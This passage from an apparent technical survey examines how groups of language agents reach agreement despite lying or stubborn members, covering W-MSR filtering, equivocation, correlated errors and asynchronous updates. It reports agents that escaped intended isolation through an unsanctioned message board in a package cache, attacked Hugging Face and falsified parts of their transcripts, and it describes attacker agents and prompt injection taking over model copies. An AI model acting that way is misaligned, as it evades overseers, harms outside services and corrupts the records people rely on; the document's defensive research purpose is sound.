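W-MSR did best on both tasks but recovered less than half of the performance lost to the insider. CP-WBFT gave the highest agreement without a liar but no protection against the insider in the number game, as expected, since it trusts each agent's report of its own confidence. SAC lowered agreement even when every agent was honest. Its agents score each answer by judging whether it is correct, but in a game where any position is acceptable, none is more correct than another. That may be why SAC did better in the debates.

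Trimming worked much less well in the number game than in the trial by Anand and Pappas. Ju and colleagues found that W-MSR brought agreement to only 37%, even against a crude liar that always named an extreme position. Their group was much smaller, the agents read one another's arguments as well as their positions, and one of the three honest agents had instructions to be stubborn. The near-perfect agreement in the earlier trial may therefore depend on its set-up as much as on the filter.

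The insider had no training against the filters, so one that did might do more damage. Ju and colleagues also tested only one insider, and its effect varied with the model the honest agents used. The insider sent the same message to all its neighbours each round, so these results measure persuasion without equivocation.

### No trial has tested equivocation

As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have let a liar send language agents conflicting messages in the same round. Several others come close to the subject, but each rules equivocation out or leaves it unused:

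| Trial | What the faulty agents did | Why their peers got the same message |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Repeated a stored wrong answer | The trial used only this one behaviour |
| Zheng and colleagues | Answered with a weaker model | They were not trying to deceive anyone |
| *Colosseum* (2026) | Repeated a false claim about a colleague | They broadcast it |
| Xu and Ounis (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* | Supported a false verdict or gave misleading reasons | The protocol uses reliable broadcast |

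Lee and colleagues, whose definition of a Byzantine agent includes equivocation, list the single adversarial behaviour among the limitations of their work.

The trial in *Colosseum* used the widest range of networks: complete, path, star and three kinds of random network. Agents had to schedule meetings while several adversaries repeatedly made false claims, such as that one colleague was away all week. On most networks, belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of adversaries. The final schedule suffered less, so a false belief can spread widely without harming the decision to the same degree.

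Xu and Ounis show that a group can prevent equivocation and still lose a vote to consistent liars. In an audit of their own protocol, they found that two liars could overturn a 5–3 majority among eight honest agents. Five honest agents voted that the evidence for a claim was insufficient, and the liars joined the other three to make it 5–5. A published tie-break rule then chose the minority's verdict, and the protocol certified it. They fixed this by requiring a lead of at least one vote, which lowered the share of rounds that ended in a decision by at most two percentage points.

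No trial has tested equivocation among language agents, so nobody has measured how much conflicting private messages harm a group, or how much of that harm signatures, echoes or a shared transcript would prevent. The theorems predict that the harm depends on the network, which is straightforward to test.

### A trial that would test it

Removing a single link from a larger group is a cleaner test than the simplest design, which would compare three agents with four, the classical minimum for reaching agreement despite one liar. Adding a fourth agent also changes the number of honest agents, and Berdoz and colleagues found that group size affects agreement even without a liar.

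In one example network, eight honest agents are numbered 1 to 8 in a line. Each exchanges messages with every agent within two places of it in the line, which makes 13 links. A ninth agent, which may lie, exchanges messages with all eight. The network of honest agents is 2-robust, as W-MSR requires for F = 1. It would not be 2-robust without the link between agents 4 and 5, because each agent in the groups 1–4 and 5–8 would then have at most one neighbour in the other group.

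Removing that link does not affect protection against a broadcasting liar. The eight honest agents still contain a ring (1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 7, 5, 3 and back to 1), so the whole network still contains a star whose workers form a ring, which tolerates one such liar. For agents that run W-MSR with F = 1, the theorems therefore predict failure in only one of six cases:

| Ninth agent | With link 4–5 | Without link 4–5 |
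|---|---|---|
| Honest | Agree | Agree |
| Liar that broadcasts | Agree | Agree |
| Liar that equivocates | Agree | Can be kept apart |

Agents 1 to 4 start at 10 and agents 5 to 8 at 40. An honest ninth agent starts at 25. The equivocator sends each agent that agent's own current value. The broadcasting liar picks one honest agent at random in each round and sends that agent's value to everyone. Both liars see the honest values before sending anything and send only values that some honest agent holds, but they differ in whether everyone receives the same value.

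Without the link, agent 4 hears 10 from agents 2 and 3 and the equivocator, and 40 from agent 6. It discards the 40 and stays at 10. With the link, it hears 40 from agents 5 and 6 but can discard only one of those values, so it moves up from 10.

The experiment needs three kinds of honest agent:

- **Ordinary code running W-MSR.** This costs no model calls. It should reproduce the table, and it shows how many rounds to allow.
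- **Language agents behind the filter.** Code removes the values that W-MSR would discard, and the model chooses its next number after reading the rest.
- **Language agents without a filter.** No theorem covers them, so this part measures whether equivocation harms them at all and whether the missing link makes the harm worse.

The agents should send only numbers, so that a persuasive argument cannot affect the result. They should be allowed decimals, because rounding can stop the averaging early. The prompts should leave out the layout, given what El Mir and colleagues found, and the trial should run for a fixed number of rounds to avoid the problems with a vote to stop. The main measure is the gap between the highest and lowest of the honest agents' numbers after each round, and a final gap below 1 counts as agreement.

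Testing the two kinds of language agent in all six cases makes twelve conditions. With 100 runs in each, a comparison between two conditions would detect a fall in agreement from 90% to 75% about four times in five. At 30 rounds per run, the honest agents would make 300,000 model calls in total, counting the ninth agent in the runs where it is honest. Each call would have a very short prompt and reply.

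The key comparison is between the two liars on the network without the link. If filtered language agents fail to agree against the equivocator on that network but agree in the other five cases, the robustness threshold applies to them too. If they also fail when the ninth agent is honest, the problem is how the model chooses its numbers, and equivocation is not needed to explain the failure.

A second stage could replace the scripted liar with a language agent instructed to keep the others from agreeing. The software would give it a single message field in one version and a separate field for each recipient in the other. This would show whether a model equivocates when it can, and whether it does so well enough to keep the two groups from agreeing with each other. The published pseudocode of Berdoz and colleagues already labels each message with its recipient, so their simulator might need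 little change.

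## Whether language agents meet the theorems' assumptions

The W-MSR theorems assume that at most F agents are faulty and that agents average the values they keep, do so every round, communicate only over the links in the design, and exchange messages in step. Any of these assumptions can fail in a group of language agents, even without an attack. A designer can test each one before relying on a robustness calculation, and can enforce some in code.

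### How far language agents depart from averaging

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured how language agents revise a belief after hearing from one peer. Each test began with a chat history in which the agent had already stated how confident it was in a claim, for example 35%. The agent then read a peer's figure and gave a new one. The 45 claims included true statements, popular myths and open questions. The tests varied the starting figure, the peer's figure and the wording. Including controls without a peer, there were 73,080 exchanges across eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters.

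Under any averaging rule, the new figure lies between the agent's old figure and the peer's. Often it did not:

| Model | Outside that range | Outside it, against the model's own drift | Moved away from the peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68.3% | 38.0% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.9% | 10.2% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.3% | 8.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.1% | 12.7% | 21.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.2% |
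| Gemma-2-9B | 38.0% | 4.9% | 24.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.4% | 3.7% | 14.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.2% | 8.5% | 4.7% |

The models also changed their figures when asked to reconsider without hearing from a peer, so the third column counts only moves in the direction opposite to this drift. The second column overstates how badly the models handle disagreement, because in a seventh of the exchanges the peer's figure equalled the agent's own and almost any change left the range. The last column covers only exchanges in which the two figures were at least 30 points apart.

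The drift can add up, so range validity can fail even when no agent lies. In simulations based on these measurements, groups running the two smallest models ended with the same average belief whether they started at 0.3 or at 0.7. Groups running four of the eight models came to believe popular myths.

Dhayalkar concludes that the choice of network hardly matters. In groups of twelve real agents, changing the network moved the final belief in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. In simulated groups of 10,000, algebraic connectivity (λ, the Laplacian eigenvalue that gives a quick lower bound on robustness) explained none of the variation in the final average.

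This is weak evidence against choosing a network for its robustness. Algebraic connectivity predicts how fast plain averaging converges, not where it ends. In a large network with randomly scattered starting beliefs, even perfect averaging usually ends near the mean of those beliefs, however the agents are linked. r-robustness concerns whether faulty agents can stop honest ones from agreeing. Dhayalkar did not measure r-robustness, and the experiments included neither a filter nor an agent that told different peers different things.

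Only some of the departures from classical theory matter for W-MSR. An agent that leaves the range breaks W-MSR's rule. Dhayalkar also found that exchanges shifted the average of the two agents' beliefs, and that a peer's wording changed how much weight its figure received. But W-MSR does not preserve the average either, and its weights may change from round to round as long as none falls below the minimum α.

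A designer can easily repeat the test on the model they plan to use. They give it a prior figure and a peer's figure, ask for an update, and count how often the answer falls outside the range between them. Repeating the question without a peer's figure shows how much the answer drifts on its own. The largest model in the study had 9 billion parameters, and much stronger models could behave differently.

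### Putting limits on the answer

Anand and Pappas's filter controls what the model reads but not what it answers. Suppose F = 1 and an agent with the value 12 receives 10, 11, 14 and 1,000. The filter removes 10 and 1,000, and the model reads 11 and 14 but answers 20. In the next round, 20 is an honest agent's value, so the honest range has widened and a liar can send 20 and stay within it.

Code can prevent this by clamping the answer, which means moving any answer outside a permitted interval to the nearest end of it. Here the interval runs from the lowest to the highest of the agent's own value and those it kept, so 20 becomes 14. If no honest agent has more than F faulty neighbours, the values that W-MSR keeps lie within the honest range. The clamped answer then does too, whatever the model answers, which restores range validity.

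Clamping does not guarantee agreement. A model that always repeats its own value stays in range but never moves, and two agents that adopt each other's values can swap them forever. The convergence proof requires every kept value to have some minimum weight, which code can supply by averaging the W-MSR result with the clamped answer:

$$x_i[t+1] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{W-MSR average}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{clamped answer}).$$

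In the example, the W-MSR average of 11, 12 and 14 is 12.33 and the clamped answer is 14, so the new value is halfway between them, at 13.17. Any clamped answer is a weighted average of the kept values. The combined update is therefore a valid W-MSR update in which each of the three values has a weight of at least 1/6, and the theorems apply in full. If the model's judgement adds nothing useful, the designer can leave it out and compute the average in code.

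Agents that must hold whole numbers have to round their averages, and the rounding rule can prevent agreement. If the code always rounds up, an agent that holds 3 and computes an average of 2.5 returns to 3, and on some networks this keeps every agent stuck at its current value. *Resilient Randomized Quantized Consensus* (Dibaji, Ishii and Tempo, 2017) uses random rounding instead, so that 12.33 becomes 12 about two-thirds of the time and 13 otherwise. The paper proves that, when each liar sends the same value to all its neighbors, honest agents reach exactly the same number in finite time with probability 1 if and only if the network is (F+1, F+1)-robust.

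Random rounding also ends the deadlock in the five-agent vote. With X as 0, Y as 1 and F = 1, A's filtered average is 0.25, so A has a 25% chance of switching to 1. The other three honest agents are equally likely to switch. In each round that begins with a two–two split, the four have about a 7% chance of all choosing the same option, even if E keeps sending each agent that agent's own value. E can therefore only delay the decision. Once the four agree, each discards any different value from E.

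### Members that refuse to move

An agent that never changes its value breaks the W-MSR rule even if its value is correct, so it counts towards F. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how such an agent affects a group of language agents.

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe the agents with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed for human opinions. Each agent updates its belief b by

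$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma s_i + (1-\gamma)\Big[\alpha b_i(t) + (1-\alpha)\sum_j w_{ij} b_j(t)\Big].$$

Here s is the agent's first belief, γ is its attachment to that belief, α is the weight on its current belief (not the minimum weight in W-MSR), and w is the weight it gives each peer. When fitted to ten-round discussions, the model accounted for 85–98% of the variation in the agents' reported beliefs.

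In their trials, groups of agents answered commonsense questions and chose software tools, while one agent, the attacker, had instructions to defend a wrong answer and rebut its peers. On questions that the group got right without the attacker, the researchers measured how many of the honest agents' answers turned from right to wrong. In groups of six, 65% of these answers turned wrong when the attacker was at the hub of a star network, 33% in an all-to-all network, and 24% when the attacker was an outer member of a star.

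The model helps explain this order. Let ψ be the share of an honest agent's settled belief that comes from its peers rather than from its own first view. Using the formulas of Abedini and colleagues, one can calculate how large ψ must be before a completely stubborn attacker contributes more than half of the group's average final belief. For six agents that give their peers equal weight, the thresholds are:

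| Attacker's position | Attacker dominates if ψ exceeds |
|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 40% |
| Any place in an all-to-all network | 77% |
| Outer member of a star | 87% |

If honest agents have no attachment to their first views, ψ is 100%, and one stubborn agent eventually wins over everyone in any connected network.

Dhayalkar instead found that stubborn members fragment a group. Fixing up to 10% of agents at a belief of 0.95 moved the final average by at most 0.15, but with Llama-3.1-8B the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 100% to 0%. The designs differ in several ways that could explain the contrast:

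| | Abedini and colleagues | Dhayalkar |
|---|---|---|
| Group | 4–8 language agents | 10,000 simulated agents |
| Stubborn members | One | Up to 10% |
| What they send | Arguments for a wrong answer | A number in a fixed sentence |
| What each honest agent hears per round | All its neighbours | One random neighbour |
| Main measure | Right answers turned wrong | Average and spread of beliefs |

Even when 10% of members are fixed, an agent in the simulation meets a fixed member only about three times in thirty rounds, and never hears an argument. The test for consensus, which requires the standard deviation of beliefs to fall below 0.12, may also exaggerate the fragmentation. If the calculation includes the fixed members, and 10% of agents are fixed at 0.95, the standard deviation exceeds 0.12 whenever everyone else agrees on a value below 0.55.

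The two results are therefore compatible. An insider that argues with a small group every round can persuade it, while a minority that others seldom hear may only keep the group from reaching agreement. The trials by Abedini and colleagues also show that the network's layout matters when it includes an attacker.

Neither study used W-MSR, which would keep a stubborn member from pulling honest agents outside the range of honest values if F were large enough to include that member. Honest agents that stay attached to their first views are harder to accommodate, because they may stay within that range but settle on different values. Abedini and colleagues note that telling agents to be stubborn protects them from persuasion but also makes it harder for them to agree.

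One defence rates agents on ten questions with known answers to reduce the attacker's influence. With Qwen3-235B, this cut the attack's success rate from 22% to 3%. The rate rose to 61% when the attacker answered those ten questions correctly, and further checks at random times brought it down to 8%. W-MSR keeps no ratings, so behaving well at first does not exempt an agent from its filter.

A designer can check for stubbornness by placing a scripted member, which always repeats one answer, at different points in the network and seeing how far the others move. The designer can also run the group again with different first answers to see whether the honest agents' final answers still depend on them.

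### One flaw can exceed F

The theorems assume that there are never more than F faults, but not that faults are independent. Independence matters when a designer chooses F. Suppose each of nine agents fails on 5% of tasks. If they fail independently, more than two fail together on 0.8% of tasks. If they are copies that always fail together, all nine fail on 5% of tasks, and a design with F = 2 breaks down six times as often.

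Honest agents can also share mistakes, which can move the whole range of their values away from the truth. In designs that count unreliable agents towards F, such as Lee and colleagues', shared mistakes can also push the count above F.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that each had answers from 100 people. All nine models disagreed with the human majority on 5.1% of the items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item in 1,000. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes that k models are worth as

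$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi},$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of two models. It was 0.391, so nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of models would be worth more than 2.6. Some of the items were ones on which people themselves disagreed, so the result may be less severe for questions with clear answers.

Clearer answers do not remove the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

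Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why mixing families may achieve little. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term remains even if the errors are independent. One set of tests inferred the models' judgements from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose slightly.

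Stronger models may not solve this either, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. High confidence also doesn't reliably show that a shared answer is right. In a small exploratory comparison of GPT-4.1 with Claude models, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when both gave the same wrong answer, both were often highly confident in it.

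A designer should therefore run the whole group on questions with known answers and count how many agents fail on each one, rather than rely on correlations between pairs of agents. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that, on open-ended maths, code and science questions, pairwise correlations understate how often all the models fail at once by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

Without known answers, the designer can still test whether two agents share errors by using pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72". An agent that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two agents that both accept the pair share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that this test caught 30–78% of the errors that pairs of models shared in their written answers. The test misses errors where both agents accept the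 false claim and reject the true one.

These studies measured mistakes rather than successful attacks, but copies of one model with the same instructions probably share security weaknesses too. If a hidden instruction in a web page takes over one copy, it may take over every copy that reads the page. Unless the designer has evidence to the contrary, F should cover all of those copies together.

### Links that are not on the diagram

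In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 went on to attack the AI platform Hugging Face.

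The intended network had no links between the agents, but they communicated through a shared repository from which they downloaded software packages. They posted messages by creating directories in its cache, which required only the permissions needed to install packages. More than fifty agents had joined within a few hours. One agent came to coordinate much of the work and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments posted in the cache.

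LeBlanc and colleagues proved that adding a link never lowers robustness, but a hidden link can still cause harm. A message that an agent reads in a cache reaches the model without passing through the filter. An agent that can leave private messages there can also equivocate, even if the official channel is a shared transcript. A hidden link can also put a faulty agent in contact with more honest ones. In the ring of thirty agents with a liar at every third position, each honest agent hears one liar, but if all thirty agents find a common message board, each honest agent can hear all ten liars.

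A designer can look for hidden links by placing a random string in one agent's workspace and searching the other agents' inputs for it. If the string appears where no path in the network diagram could have carried it, the agents have another channel. A search that finds nothing does not rule out hidden links, so the designer should also list every service the agents share and record its traffic.

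That record has to be outside the agents' control. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the study evaluated, making it appear that the agents had run a different command. The study missed a small fraction of the communication and relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, so its counts are approximate. With a reliable record, the designer can repeat the robustness test using the links that the agents actually use, and recount the faulty neighbours each honest agent may have. The designer also has to close any channel that bypasses the filter, because no robustness score accounts for it.

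### Late messages and agents out of step

A liar that sends everyone the same message can still show different values to different peers if the peers read at different times. In an example from Dibaji and colleagues, six agents all hear one another and F = 2. Agents 1 and 2 are liars, and agents 3 to 6 each start with their own agent number as their value.

| Time step | Agents that update | Values the liars show |
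|---|---|---|
| Even | 3 and 4 | 1 and 2 |
| Odd | 5 and 6 | 7 and 8 |

At even steps, agents 3 and 4 discard the liars' low values and the values of agents 5 and 6, so they listen only to each other. At odd steps, agents 5 and 6 discard the liars' high values and the values of agents 3 and 4. The group ends with one pair at a value of 3 or 4 and the other at 5 or 6. If all the honest agents had updated at the same time, this network would have been robust enough for them to agree.

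Against liars that send every peer the same message, (F+1, F+1)-robustness is enough only when agents update at the same time. Dibaji and colleagues prove that (2F+1)-robustness is enough when agents update at different times, as long as no agent goes more than a fixed number of steps without updating. With one liar in an all-to-all network, this stronger condition raises the minimum from three agents to five.

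Late messages have a similar effect. In *Resilient Consensus of Second-Order Agent Networks*, Dibaji and Ishii (2017) studied vehicles that use the latest position received from each neighbour. They proved that (2F+1)-robustness is again sufficient and (F+1, F+1)-robustness is still necessary. The delays must have an upper limit, but the vehicles don't need to know it.

A designer who has built a (2F+1)-robust network to withstand equivocators therefore needs no extra links to handle broadcasting liars and late messages. These two papers do not cover equivocators and late messages together. If links are scarce, relaying may help. Yuan and Ishii simulated a six-agent network that was too sparse for ordinary W-MSR to withstand one broadcasting liar. When values were relayed over two hops, the honest agents agreed even though they updated at different times and relayed values arrived late.

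If messages arrive without delay, honest agents can also choose at random when to update. Dibaji and colleagues show that (F+1, F+1)-robustness is again sufficient in this case. A liar cannot predict who will read its next value, and sometimes all the honest agents update at once. When messages are late, the network still needs more robustness, because a liar can exploit the delays to show agents different values.

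A designer can check the timing by logging when each agent reads each message and when it updates. If two agents read different versions of a shared entry before the same update, the group is not running in synchronous rounds, so the software has to enforce them.
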